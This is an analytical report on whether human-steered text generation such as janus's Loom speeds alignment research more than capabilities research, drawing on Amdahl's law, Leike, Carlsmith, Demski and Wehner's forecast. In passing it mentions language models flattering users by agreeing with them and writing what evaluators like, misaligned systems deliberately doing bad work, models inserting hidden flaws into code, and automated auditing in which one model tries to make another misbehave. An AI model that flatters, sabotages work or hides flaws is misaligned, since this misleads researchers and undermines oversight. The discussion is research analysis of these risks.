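# Does human-steered text generation help alignment research more than capabilities research?

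## Steering a language model by hand, and what a research bottleneck is

Capabilities research makes AI systems more able. Alignment research tries to make them pursue what their developers or users intend. The two overlap, since training a model on human ratings makes it better at following instructions and more useful as a product, but most projects belong mainly to one field. Researchers in both fields now use language models, which are programs that continue a text, in their research. Some alignment researchers hope that having a person steer a model as it writes will help their field more than it helps capabilities research. Whether they are right depends on what the method speeds up and what slows each field down.

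### Branching text and the Cyborgism proposal

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same opening can produce many different continuations. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, proposed keeping many of these continuations and extending any of them, so that the text grows into a tree. They built a writing interface around GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, and tried it with five users. They also noticed that branches tend to differ in ways worth reading where the probability is spread over many tokens, but that forcing an alternative mostly produces incoherence where the model puts more than 99% of the probability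 on a single token.

Nicholas Kees and a researcher who goes by janus turned this way of writing into a proposal for alignment research. Their post *Cyborgism* (February 2023) was partly a reply to OpenAI's plan to hand alignment work to automated research assistants. Kees and janus thought that building such assistants would bring dangerous autonomous agents closer. They wanted the person to supply the goals and direction, and the model to supply raw material. Human-steered text generation here means that a language model proposes many continuations of a text and a person chooses, edits and redirects them.

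Kees and janus had in mind a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not been tuned as an assistant. Tuning makes a model's answers more reliable, but it also makes them more alike, which they count as a loss. A company with a public chatbot has to worry about its worst answers, but Kees and janus argue that variety is valuable to a researcher who throws away most of the output and cares about the best answers.

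For example, suppose one continuation in twenty contains something worth keeping. Five independent draws would then include at least one good continuation about 23% of the time, and a hundred draws would do so more than 99% of the time. But somebody would have to read all hundred continuations and recognise the good ones.

### Loom, and what janus did with it

janus began in 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The game showed one continuation at a time, and each retry took about fifteen seconds. janus found that the first continuation was usually far below the best one available, so the retry button mattered a great deal, and often several continuations of the same passage deserved a future. After some improvised workarounds, janus wrote Loom, an interface that generates continuations in batches, stores them as a tree and lets the user jump to any point in the tree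 and carry on from there.

In *Cyborgism*, janus describes generating a batch of continuations, picking one, and generating again from the next branching point, usually no more than a paragraph later. A batch usually had fewer than five continuations, but sometimes upwards of a hundred when none of the earlier ones were good. janus calls this "manual iterative rejection sampling" and steered mostly by choosing, writing very little by hand, often only half a sentence or a single word. Each chosen passage becomes part of the text from which the model predicts, so a series of small choices can make the text very different from what the model would have produced by itself. The largest tree janus made this way had about 10,000 pages, and its longest single branch had about 300.

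*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a primer on the method, describes another team that used smaller numbers, generating five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and fewer than three a few levels further in, partly to save time. It also warns that without good tools the human can become the bottleneck, and the human and model together may then get less done than an autonomous agent would.

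janus used the method mostly for open-ended thinking: trying out new framings and concepts in alignment, imagining futures with more powerful AI, drafting forum posts from outlines and arguing with simulated alignment researchers. The ideas were often set inside a story or an invented comment thread, because a base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. GPT-3 was good at producing elaborate alignment proposals. It became a running joke that when a collaborator suggested an idea, janus would reply that the model had come up with it weeks earlier.

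GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, janus reports. The model was too weak, and direct contributions to alignment are hard to make anyway. The main benefit, janus says, was indirect. By using GPT-3 for hours a day, janus learned how language models behave, which fed into later writing about them. This use also made odd behaviour easier to notice and gave janus practice for steering stronger models. One early lesson was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2020, janus wrote about this technique, about two years before it became widely known. It makes models better at hard problems, so its value was not confined to alignment. Kees and janus regard the use of such tools by capabilities researchers as the weakest point of their plan.

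All this is one person's account of a tool they built, with no comparison against working without it, and the intensive period lasted only about six months. I would not infer a speedup from it, and neither do Kees and janus, who call much of their evidence anecdotal. The model, GPT-3, is also very old now. janus expected the next generation to be much more directly useful, and *textile*, a later interface that uses the same branching method, connects to models such as Claude and Gemini.

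### The stages of a research project

Suppose researchers want a model to give fewer false answers. Somebody has the idea that a certain change to the training data might help, and somebody judges whether it is worth a month of work and the computing power to test it. The researchers then build the training code and a test of truthfulness, and run the experiments. Finally, they interpret the results, since false answers may have become rarer only because the model now declines to answer. In a theoretical project, an argument or a proof replaces the code and experiments, but somebody still has to have the idea, judge it and check the result.

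Real projects repeat these stages many times. The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) described a cycle of hypotheses, experiments and results. Epoch AI's online account of those interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, reports that forming hypotheses is fast, implementation is time-consuming, and both are crucial. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks, on the model of the US government's database of occupations. Its compilers split a task in two whenever they expected AI to automate the halves at very different times.

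That is a good reason to separate generating ideas from judging them. janus's routine makes generating ideas almost effortless and leaves the judging to a person. That judgment requires research taste, the ability to tell which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

### When one stage limits the whole

A stage of a project is a bottleneck when improving it would raise the project's output and improving the other stages would do little. Work usually queues up in front of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives two examples from the company, which develops the Claude models. Once engineers with AI tools were producing much more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. Staff working with the models also came up with far more ideas and initiatives than the company could pursue.

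The same test applies to a whole field. Research is compute-bound when the computing power for experiments limits progress, so more ideas or labour add little. It is ideation-bound when the supply of good ideas limits progress, so more compute or engineering adds little. Economists have models for the cases between these extremes, where plenty of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another.

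For time, there is a simple formula. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the argument behind it in 1967, about computers, and people now apply it to organisations as well:

S = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the stage that improves, s is how many times faster that stage becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If the original job takes 1 unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1−p, and the improved part takes p/s instead of p. The new time is the sum of these two, and S is the original time divided by the new time.

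A commenter on *Cyborgism* illustrated the point with a cake. Suppose the cake needs 30 minutes of preparation and 30 minutes in the oven, so p = 0.5. If helpers make the preparation three times as fast, it takes 10 minutes, the cake is ready after 40 minutes instead of 60, and S = 1.5. If they make the preparation a hundred times as fast, S is only 1.98. No number of helpers can raise S to 2, because the cake still needs 30 minutes in the oven. In general, S cannot exceed 1/(1−p).

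| Share of time in the stage (p) | Stage 2× faster | Stage 10× faster | Stage takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05× | 1.10× | 1.11× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 5.26× | 10× |

The cake example was a reply to another commenter, who had objected that Amdahl's law limits how much the method can help. Asked whether the human was in effect the oven, this critic said basically yes, because a person still has to read and choose however fast the model writes. The critic added that it would be very surprising if the method raised the rate of research by even 50%. That was a guess, but the table shows that a 50% increase would require the stages the model speeds up to make up more than a third of the work.

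The bottleneck also moves. If a stage that took half the total time becomes ten times faster, it takes up only about 9% of the new total, so speeding it up further saves little time.

Amdahl's law misses something important when the stage being sped up is having ideas. It compares how long the *same* piece of work takes before and after, so it fits a tool that delivers the same ideas sooner. If researchers form hypotheses quickly, as Owen's interviewees reported, such a tool saves little time. But an idea that took an afternoon can determine whether the next three months of work are worthwhile. Suppose one project in ten succeeds, and better ideas raise that to two in ten. The field then has twice as many successes, even though no project takes less time. So a field can be short of good ideas even if its researchers spend hardly any time having them, and records of how they spend their time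 can't show whether it is.

### Faster at a stage, faster as a field, faster than another field

Claims about AI and research often treat the speedup of one stage as the speedup of a whole field, though the two can differ greatly. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated what this might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then under his basic model each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, which coding tools do not supply. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of how much labour counts relative to compute to get a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8 times, for the company's research and development as a whole.

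The middle figure is higher than the 2× that Amdahl's law would allow for a stage that takes half the time, because Kwa's model lets extra code partly substitute for other work. Only the eightfold rise in code is a measurement, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The other two figures depend on the model, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. But the figure falls from eight times at one stage to less than two for the whole, and the direction of that fall is hard to dispute.

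The differential speedup is the speedup a tool gives one field divided by the speedup it gives another. Suppose field A spends half its time on ideas and field B a tenth, and a tool makes the idea stage ten times faster in both. By Amdahl's law, A speeds up 1.82 times and B 1.10 times, so the ratio is about 1.65 in A's favour. If generated ideas are much harder to check in A, so that the tool makes A's idea stage only 1.2 times faster, A's speedup drops to 1.09 and its advantage disappears, even though A spends five times as large a share of its time on ideas. The differential speedup therefore depends on how well the tool works in each field as well as on the share of time each field spends on ideas.

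The other field can speed up even when the ratio is favourable. In the first version of the example, B still progresses 10% faster than before. If B is capabilities research, alignment researchers get more done per month but have fewer months before more powerful systems arrive.

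## The view that idea generation helps alignment research more

The hope that a tool like Loom favours alignment research depends on what each field lacks. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Compute, experiments and engineering limit capabilities research, so more ideas would add little to it.
2. A shortage of good ideas limits alignment research.
3. Human-steered text generation gives researchers more good ideas, and works about as well in alignment as in capabilities.
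4. Therefore, human-steered text generation speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the second half of premise 3. A tool that produced excellent ideas for training models but useless ones for aligning them wouldn't help alignment, however badly alignment researchers needed ideas.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the whole argument. The people who come closest each assert part of it, and most had other tools in mind.

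### What Kees and janus claim

*Cyborgism* aims to speed up alignment more than capabilities, but it gives only part of the argument for this view. Kees and janus describe capabilities research as more empirical, with faster feedback, more explicit mathematics and progress made largely by trial and error. They describe alignment research as wordier and more philosophical, and say it often lacks contact with reality. They add that this is less true of some directions, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes internally.

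They also say that alignment feels pre-paradigmatic, meaning it lacks agreed problems, methods and standards of success. Some of the uses they propose for a language model would suit such a field. After months on a problem, a person finds it hard to see it afresh, whereas a base model starts from whatever text the user supplies. The model has also been trained on far more text than anyone could read, so it may match a problem to something similar elsewhere. And it could translate an argument from one theoretical vocabulary into another, which would help researchers who don't share one.

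Kees and janus acknowledge that all of this would also help someone trying to invent a better training method. They think capabilities research gets too much credit for rigour, because its mathematics often only sketches an intuition and its progress comes from trial and error. They conclude that researchers who have come this far without much understanding of intelligence might benefit a lot from better thinking. A supporter of premise 1 could draw almost the opposite conclusion, that a field that advances by trial and error may have little use for deep ideas.

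Their reading seems at least as plausible. Progress through trial and error shows that a field can advance without deep ideas, but it doesn't show what the field would do if it had them, which is what premise 1 is about.

Kees and janus say one should expect a tool to be useful to both fields before looking at it in particular, so the post doesn't conclude that the tools inherently favour alignment. They suggest looking for methods that help only alignment, but in the meantime they rely on controlling who has the tools. They suggest avoiding public demonstrations and software that works out of the box, and, if that isn't enough, keeping code private and restricting access. An early version of Loom was already open source, but the newer versions were not public. Kees and janus concede that the more a method speeds up research, the less likely such restrictions are to work, and they say alignment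 researchers should be willing to abandon the project if the risks grow too large.

Much of the post's case for human steering rests on the danger Kees and janus see in automated assistants, rather than on bottlenecks. Developers would have to train these assistants to pursue goals, stay coherent over long tasks and behave reliably. Human steering needs none of that, so it could be safer than automation even if Loom sped up alignment and capabilities research equally. Some risk remains, because a record of how a person steers is also data for training a model to steer itself, and they expect a strong temptation to use it.

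### Leike's version

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, came closer to making the whole argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes and tests alignment methods with little human direction. One objection was that such an agent would be just as good at capabilities research. Leike granted that most of his team's daily work was normal machine learning research: looking at data and plots, writing code and training models.

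He replies that researchers can concentrate on tasks that help alignment more. Alignment researchers still have to work out their field's fundamentals, so alignment should gain more than machine learning from help finding the right concepts, formalisms and lines of research. Leike adds that his team could probably become much more effective just by choosing better projects, without automating any of the engineering.

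That is good support for premise 2, especially from someone who ran an empirical team. It also answers part of the worry about daily work, because a team can spend most of its week on code and still achieve little of what it could have if it chose a poor project. But choosing projects is also the work Leike would least like to entrust to a model that might be misaligned. In human-steered text generation, a person makes that choice, although a model can still influence it through the options it offers.

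For premise 1, Leike cites past trends in which the computing power used in AI doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency doubled only every 16 months. At those rates, compute grows by a factor of about 11.5 in a year and efficiency by about 1.7. Compute supplied roughly four-fifths of the combined doublings. If researchers had found efficiency gains twice as fast while compute grew as before, total doublings per year would have risen by only about 18%.

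Leike doesn't give this argument much weight. He wasn't sure the trend would continue, and somebody might discover an architecture that replaces the transformer, the design behind most large language models. The figures also don't establish the premise, because they describe where progress in AI came from rather than what held its researchers back. A company can get most of its progress from buying chips while its researchers are short of ideas for using them. At most, the figures suggest that a research tool would speed up capabilities research more than capabilities themselves.

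### A shortage of labour is not a shortage of ideas

Leike also wrote that alignment research was "mostly talent-constrained". This differs from premise 2, though it sounds similar, because talent is a kind of labour, and research labour includes coding, running experiments, reading and writing as well as having ideas.

A group with forty promising experiments and four researchers to run them is short of labour. A tool that suggested four hundred more ideas would make matters slightly worse, because somebody would have to read them. Another group might have researchers to spare but no project that any of them thinks worth doing. Faster programmers wouldn't help that group, but a few good ideas might.

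Leike gave a theorem prover, then hypothetical, as an example of a safe system that would clearly be useful. Given a mathematical statement, it would return a proof or a counterexample. Akash Wasil agreed in *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* (2022) that this would be safe and helpful. But even with unlimited labour for proofs, people would still have to identify a useful line of research, develop it far enough to express it in mathematics, and supply the statement to prove.

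The best-developed argument for an advantage to alignment concerns labour. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate of labour relative to compute Kwa used, and Josh You made this argument in an online discussion in April 2025. They were responding to the worry that once AI systems automate AI research, progress will be too fast for anyone to solve alignment in time. They argued that the same systems could also speed up alignment research, perhaps by a similar amount, or perhaps by more because compute shortages would slow capabilities research more.

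They thought safety research might benefit more from labour because it seemed shorter of labour at the time, and because researchers could in principle solve a large part of the problem by theory alone, without computing power for experiments. That seems harder in capabilities research. Alignment research may also come to an end, since a method that kept working as systems became more capable could settle the problem more or less for good, while capabilities researchers would go on looking for better algorithms.

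Greenblatt gave the example of a company that devotes 5% of its resources to alignment and keeps that share the same once it has human-level AI. As its AI systems improve, the same 5% produces more and better alignment work, so alignment might keep pace. He didn't claim it would, and he thought pausing capabilities work for even a few years at that point would improve the situation massively.

Some safety research takes a lot of compute. Anthropic researchers looked for the concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet represents internally, and thought that finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model did. Anthropic has also argued that it needs frontier models to do safety research, so at least one leading company isn't relying on theory alone.

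Even if Greenblatt and You are right, their argument gives little support to Loom, because it favours systems that can do every kind of research work. Human-steered text generation produces raw ideas that a person has to spend hours choosing among, so it uses up labour in a field that is short of it. Their argument about labour overlaps with the argument about idea generation only in theoretical work, where most of the labour is thinking.

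Automation might also remove the difference between the fields. Leike expected that with enough automation, a company could move its chips between alignment and capabilities research as needed. He saw this as an advantage, because asking for more compute is easier than asking colleagues to stop their work. But researchers in both fields would then want the same chips. Wasil replied that the main question would be how much a company used its systems for each field, and that somebody would still have to ask the capabilities researchers to stop.

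### Could AI be unusually good at finding new paradigms?

Premise 3 would be much stronger if language models were better at producing new frameworks than at other research tasks. Wasil lists this possibility among the reasons alignment might be easier to automate than capabilities research. He suggests that AI assistants "might be uniquely good at discovering new paradigms", more so than at running experiments. This ability would be most useful in a field that has no agreed framework. He also notes that far more effort has gone into capabilities research, so alignment may have easier discoveries left. But he also gives reasons for the opposite view, including that capabilities research has clearer measures of success, and he bets that alignment will be harder to automate.

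A reader asked whether Wasil had any particular reason for the suggestion about paradigms. The reader could think of only one piece of evidence, janus's account of exploring many more creative directions with a language model, and didn't find it strong. The method seemed hard to scale up, and OpenAI's plan would have required scaling it. New paradigms are also hard to evaluate, and probably harder without people involved.

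The objection about scale matters less here, since human-steered text generation is meant to keep a person involved, but evaluation is still difficult. It takes a long time to find out whether a framing deserves to become a paradigm, because other researchers have to adopt it and find that it settles questions they couldn't settle before. Researchers would still have to test a large tree of interesting framings in this way.

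The most relevant case in *Cyborgism* is probably *Simulators*, an earlier post by janus that offered a new way of thinking about language models, as systems that simulate whatever process might have produced a text. janus explored some of its concepts with GPT-3, but counts the framework among the indirect benefits of using the model. The framework came mainly from studying a new and unfamiliar kind of system closely, which may be a real advantage for alignment researchers, who study how such models behave. But the case is weak evidence that a model can propose a paradigm, and a better understanding of language models also helps people build them.

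The table shows how much of the argument each of these people accepts.

| | Compute, experiments and engineering limit capabilities | Ideas limit alignment | AI tools supply the ideas | Alignment gains more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kees and janus | Partly; better thinking might also help a lot | Suggested, not stated | Hoped for, on anecdotal evidence | Not by default; tools probably help both |
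| Leike | Raised, but given little weight | Partly; also short of talent | Expected of automated researchers | Yes, on well-chosen tasks |
| Greenblatt and You | Yes, as regards compute | No; short of labour | Not their subject | Perhaps, from automated labour |
| Wasil | Listed as a reason | Partly; people must still find the research agendas | Listed as a possibility | Bets against it |

### What the argument would be worth if it were true

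Suppose that generating ideas takes 10% of the time in a capabilities project and 60% in an alignment project, and that a tool makes this stage three times as fast in both. The shares are invented. By Amdahl's law, the speedups are:

Capabilities: 1/(0.9 + 0.1/3) ≈ 1.07

Alignment: 1/(0.4 + 0.6/3) ≈ 1.67

The differential speedup is about 1.56 in favour of alignment, mostly because of the assumed shares of time spent on ideas. With those shares fixed, the tool could work much worse in alignment and still favour it, because speeding up alignment's idea stage by more than about 12.5% would be enough to beat the 1.07 speedup in capabilities. But if alignment projects spend only 15% of their time on ideas, which is more plausible for a team that works the way Leike describes, alignment speeds up by a factor of 1.11 and the ratio falls to 1.04.

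*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Leike as saying in March 2022 that most time spent on empirical alignment research is similar to time spent on machine learning research. The 60% figure therefore fits conceptual and theoretical work much better than it fits the whole field.

The example also assumes that the tool creates no extra work elsewhere. If checking the generated ideas added a third of the original project time in alignment and nothing in capabilities, alignment's advantage would disappear. Whether checking is harder in alignment depends on feedback quality, meaning how quickly, cheaply and reliably researchers can tell whether an idea worked.

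More seriously, Amdahl's law leaves out any improvement in the ideas themselves. Better ideas could make more capabilities experiments succeed, even though ideas take only 10% of the time. Premise 1 therefore has to mean that better ideas would not help capabilities researchers get much more out of the chips they have, not just that these researchers spend little time on ideas or want more chips.

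Suppose, finally, that the speedups of 1.07 for capabilities research and 1.67 for alignment research are right, and that capabilities researchers, at their old pace, are ten years from building systems that would be dangerous if misaligned. If both fields use the tool, capabilities researchers get there in about 9.3 years, and alignment researchers do 15.6 years' worth of work at their old pace in that time. If only alignment researchers use it, they have the full ten years and do 16.7 years' worth. Keeping the tool secret would add only about one year's worth of alignment work, so there would be little reason not to publish it.

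If the tool instead sped up both fields by a factor of 1.67, the dangerous systems would arrive after six years, with ten years' worth of alignment work done, the same amount as without the tool. The entire benefit would then come from secrecy. The precautions that Kees and janus recommend make much more sense in this case, which is also closer to what they say to expect from a new research tool.

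## The view that capabilities research gains more

People who expect capabilities research to gain more think that AI help works best where researchers can measure success, and that capabilities researchers can do so more often. They therefore reject the assumption, made in the argument for an alignment advantage, that the tool would work about as well in both fields. If they are right, a field can be very short of ideas and still gain little from a tool that produces them, because researchers can't tell which ones are good.

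### Why cheap ideas make feedback matter more

Suppose a tool gives two fields the same number of ideas, and 5 in every 100 are good. Researchers in the first field have a test that passes 90% of good ideas and only 5% of bad ones. From 100 ideas they keep, on average, 4.5 good ones and 4.75 bad ones, so almost half of the ideas they keep are good. Researchers in the second field have only their own judgement, which passes 60% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones. They keep 3 good ideas and 38 bad ones, so about 7% are good, hardly better than the 5% they would get by picking at random. If the tool improves until 10 ideas in 100 are good, that share rises only to about 14%.

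These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why feedback quality matters so much when a method produces far more than anyone can use. The speed and cost of feedback also matter. A team can check a hundred ideas in a week if each takes an hour of computing, but if each takes an expert a month of thought, most will never get a proper check.

Feedback also affects how good the models are. Developers can train a model directly on any result they can score, so models tend to improve fastest at work with clear checks. Capabilities researchers might therefore get better suggestions and also find them easier to sort. The advantage in quality should be smaller for the kind of base model janus used, which has had no such training.

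The record of AI-assisted discovery gives the general claim mixed support. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. By August, the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematics somewhat, but the discovery of better solutions to optimisation problems had not sped up dramatically. The vulnerability result fits the claim well, since an attack on a program either works or doesn't, but the optimisation result fits badly, because optimisation problems come with a score. Companies may be keeping some discoveries to themselves, and solutions that people have worked on for years may be harder to improve. Still, a clear score doesn't seem to be enough for a large speedup.

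### Three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it.

In "number go up" research, the main question is whether some precise measure improved. Carlsmith's standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. To test a change to the training method, a researcher can train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare their losses. Capabilities research is known for having many such measures.

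The questions in normal science are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. Scientists still agree fairly often, and Carlsmith gives two reasons. Experiments repeatedly test their ideas against data, and mathematics lets them check some of their reasoning formally. Fields that lack these seem weaker to him. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments and have to fit their theories to whatever data exist.

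In conceptual research, people have neither kind of check when they need to judge the work, so they can only think about it, argue and come to a view. Philosophy and futurism are the clearest cases. In alignment, Carlsmith includes work on what an agent is, on how AI systems might become dangerous, and on proposed methods that nobody can test yet. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it wouldn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

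Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because evaluators have only human judgement to rely on, and its record there is much weaker than in the sciences. Philosophers keep disagreeing about the same questions, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Readers also have less reason to believe that a language model is trying to get an argument right than that a colleague is, since training may have taught the model to write what evaluators like. Human-steered text generation could make this worse, because somebody who repeatedly picks the most appealing continuation may end up with a very persuasive version of what they already believed.

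Carlsmith thinks capabilities research has some of the same difficulties, since capabilities researchers also have to interpret odd results and choose between experiments. He also thinks much alignment research is normal science with unusually good tools, because researchers can run experiments at computer speed and look inside the systems they study. These experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments, though this could change if researchers had to repeat the early stages of training to find out where misalignment comes from.

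Alignment researchers also have some quantitative measures. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave in an invented scenario and a third judges the transcript. The method is very imperfect, but it has helped guide work on Anthropic's models, which improved a lot over six months in 2025. A researcher with a hundred ideas for making a model behave better can therefore test at least some of them much as a capabilities researcher would.

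However, mistakes may do more harm in alignment research. If a bad idea ruins a training run, the team can start again, but a flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe might be found only after somebody has relied on it. Alignment researchers may therefore need better feedback than capabilities researchers do, but the feedback they get in conceptual work is worse.

This is a problem for the case for Loom, because generated ideas are hardest to judge in conceptual work. That is also where the claim that alignment is short of ideas is most plausible, since researchers don't even agree on a framework, and janus mostly used Loom for framings and concepts.

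### Working code and "garbage"

In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (April 2024), Abram Demski, who studies the mathematical and philosophical foundations of agency, reported that language models helped him with programming but not with technical safety. The models sometimes wrote junk code, but he could keep pointing out what was wrong until it worked. On technical safety, he wrote, "I just get garbage." The models agreed with whatever he said and summarised it back to him, and when they tried to reason in more detail they were usually wrong.

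Demski thought the two tasks were similar in that both turn an informal description into a formal one, either a program or a set of axioms. He could test the program by running it, but a set of axioms can be consistent and still fail to capture what its author meant, with no error message to show the mistake.

Demski had not tested this systematically, and most of his experience was with versions of Claude older than Claude 3, which came out shortly before he wrote. He thought that models might have seen much less mathematical philosophy than code in training, and that mathematical philosophy might be harder. He also noted that models help beginners more than experts, so the difference might only reflect his being a worse programmer than safety researcher. This last possibility is a serious problem for the comparison, because any alignment theorist who writes code on the side would probably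 report getting more help with code, even if the model were equally good at both. A skilled programmer with a passing interest in alignment might report the opposite.

His way of working was also very different from using Loom. He typed pages of thoughts into a chat and skimmed the replies. He had tried giving a model the beginning of a paper he wanted to read, but the continuation wasn't interesting. A reader who found the models more useful than he did for vague technical questions also had no success with long conversations. That reader usually asked one question, rephrased it and generated the answer several times, which is closer to what janus did.

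When Demski wrote *Anti-Slop Interventions?* in February 2025, he found the models better but still useful only as a sounding board. If he asked for a new proof, they would produce something plausible that assumed, somewhere in the middle, what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a little while, and he took even longer to find the flaws in proofs from OpenAI's o1. Researchers who can't check answers quickly may therefore spend more time on each wrong answer as models improve.

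In the comments on that post, Demski preferred to distinguish short-term effects from long-term ones, rather than capabilities from alignment. If a suggested improvement to an AI system fails at once, researchers discard it and lose little. Suggestions that seem to work and turn out much later to be mistaken are the problem. This distinction seems better. It classes a quick experiment on model behaviour as easy, though it is alignment research, and a change whose effects show up only after months of use as hard, even if its purpose was to make a model more capable.

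Demski's *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* (January 2026) doesn't return to the comparison with code. He still complained of low-quality output, and reported that Claude kept giving him the same five story ideas even when he changed the prompt. He suspected that training after the base-model stage causes this sameness, and he wanted base models that users could direct more precisely. On that point he is close to Kees and janus, but he was proposing a new way to train models, not reporting that existing base models had helped him.

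Other theorists described a similar split with newer models. In replies to *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a researcher reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had dramatically sped up his team's coding. He said the models were still almost always useless to them for anything novel, where they worked best as an improved search engine. Another person asked whether the newest models were any better, saying they had noticed no significant difference but had grown lazy about testing. Someone still trying out the newest models replied that it was too early to tell, though they were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

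Yet models did contribute to alignment theory in 2026. Two researchers had offered prizes for solving two open problems about "natural latents", part of an attempt to describe mathematically which concepts different minds will share. About a year later, one problem had been settled by a counterexample and the other by a proof. Both solutions relied heavily on language models and on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Once the proof was in Lean, people began competing to lower the constant in its bound, which fell from 698 to 517, then to 96, and then to below 7. This piece of alignment theory had become research with a measurable target. But people had still chosen the conjectures, and Lean can't check whether a conjecture matters for alignment.

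### Wehner's forecast

In 2026 Jan Wehner tried to compare the fields more systematically by asking in what order AI would make different areas of research ten times faster. The order matters because safety researchers could run out of time. If capabilities research reached that speed in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032, two years of very rapid progress would produce systems that nobody yet knew how to align.

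Wehner chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. Two of his safety areas go beyond alignment in the strict sense: AI control, which tries to prevent harm from systems even if they are misaligned, and tests for dangerous capabilities. He rated every area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher rating meaning that AI should speed the area up more easily, and multiplied each rating by a weight for the factor's importance:

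- **Feedback quality (weight 2.5):** how clear and accessible the signs of success are.
- **Compute versus labour (2.5):** how little a shortage of compute holds the work back.
- **Insight versus engineering (1.5):** how far the work consists of engineering and routine, which Wehner thinks language models do better than having new ideas.
- **Task length (1.0):** how short the tasks are once nobody can usefully divide them further.
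- **Company incentive (0.5):** how much AI companies want to automate the area.
- **Scheming (0.4):** how little the area would suffer if misaligned AI systems deliberately did bad work.
- **Data availability (0.2):** how many papers and how much open code there are for training a model.

To make the ratings, Wehner skimmed papers and read AI-written reports about daily work in each area. He counted papers on Google Scholar to rate data availability, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area for insight. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to rate everything, and combined their ratings with his own in a 3:5 ratio. An area's score is the weighted average of its ratings, with weights that sum to 8.6.

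| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act on long tasks) | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Generating and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work too hard for people to check alone) | 4.76 | Post-training (turning a base model into an assistant or agent) | 6.21 |
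| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Better algorithms for pre-training | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

Wehner concluded that most areas of capabilities research would speed up first. The exception is pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, which he rated only 2.12 out of 10 for compute because its experiments need so much of it. Alignment theory came last, with 10 for compute but only 1.38 for feedback and 1.50 for insight.

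He had spent about a week on the forecast and asked readers to take it lightly. He was quite uncertain about the weights and ratings, and the result is sensitive to the weights. Better AI might also speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, which would make their order less important. The model leaves out partial automation, human bottlenecks within a project, how well work divides among many AI systems, and researchers moving between areas. The scores also don't measure speedup, so a score of 6 doesn't mean twice as much acceleration as a score of 3.

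One reader thought capabilities research would lose some of its advantage in feedback. To find out whether a change makes an AI system better at tasks that take a week, researchers have to let it work for a week or find a quicker test that predicts the result. This wouldn't affect efficiency research, which tries to keep performance the same at lower cost, and pre-training researchers already have a good measure of progress, which is how well a model predicts text. But post-training and agent scaffolding could become much slower to evaluate. Wehner replied that he was happy to defer on task length but still saw feedback as the main reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first.

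Another reader pointed out that some work benefits from large amounts of mediocre material. A thousand examples of an AI system inserting a hidden flaw into code could help control researchers even if an expert would spot every flaw, but a thousand mediocre ideas about pre-training are probably of little use. Wehner agreed that this factor was missing and that it favours control research and data generation. The factor also matters for human-steered text generation, because a base model can produce many such examples.

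### What changes if the tool is good at ideas

Wehner forecast automation in general, including AI systems that write code and run experiments. His ratings can be used to examine the special case of a tool that helps a person have ideas. The following calculations are this report's, not Wehner's.

The table gives the average rating of the five areas in each field and how much each factor adds to the capabilities lead of 1.24.

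| Factor | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the capabilities lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Compute versus labour | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Insight versus engineering | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Scheming | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Company incentive | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Data availability | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Task length | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

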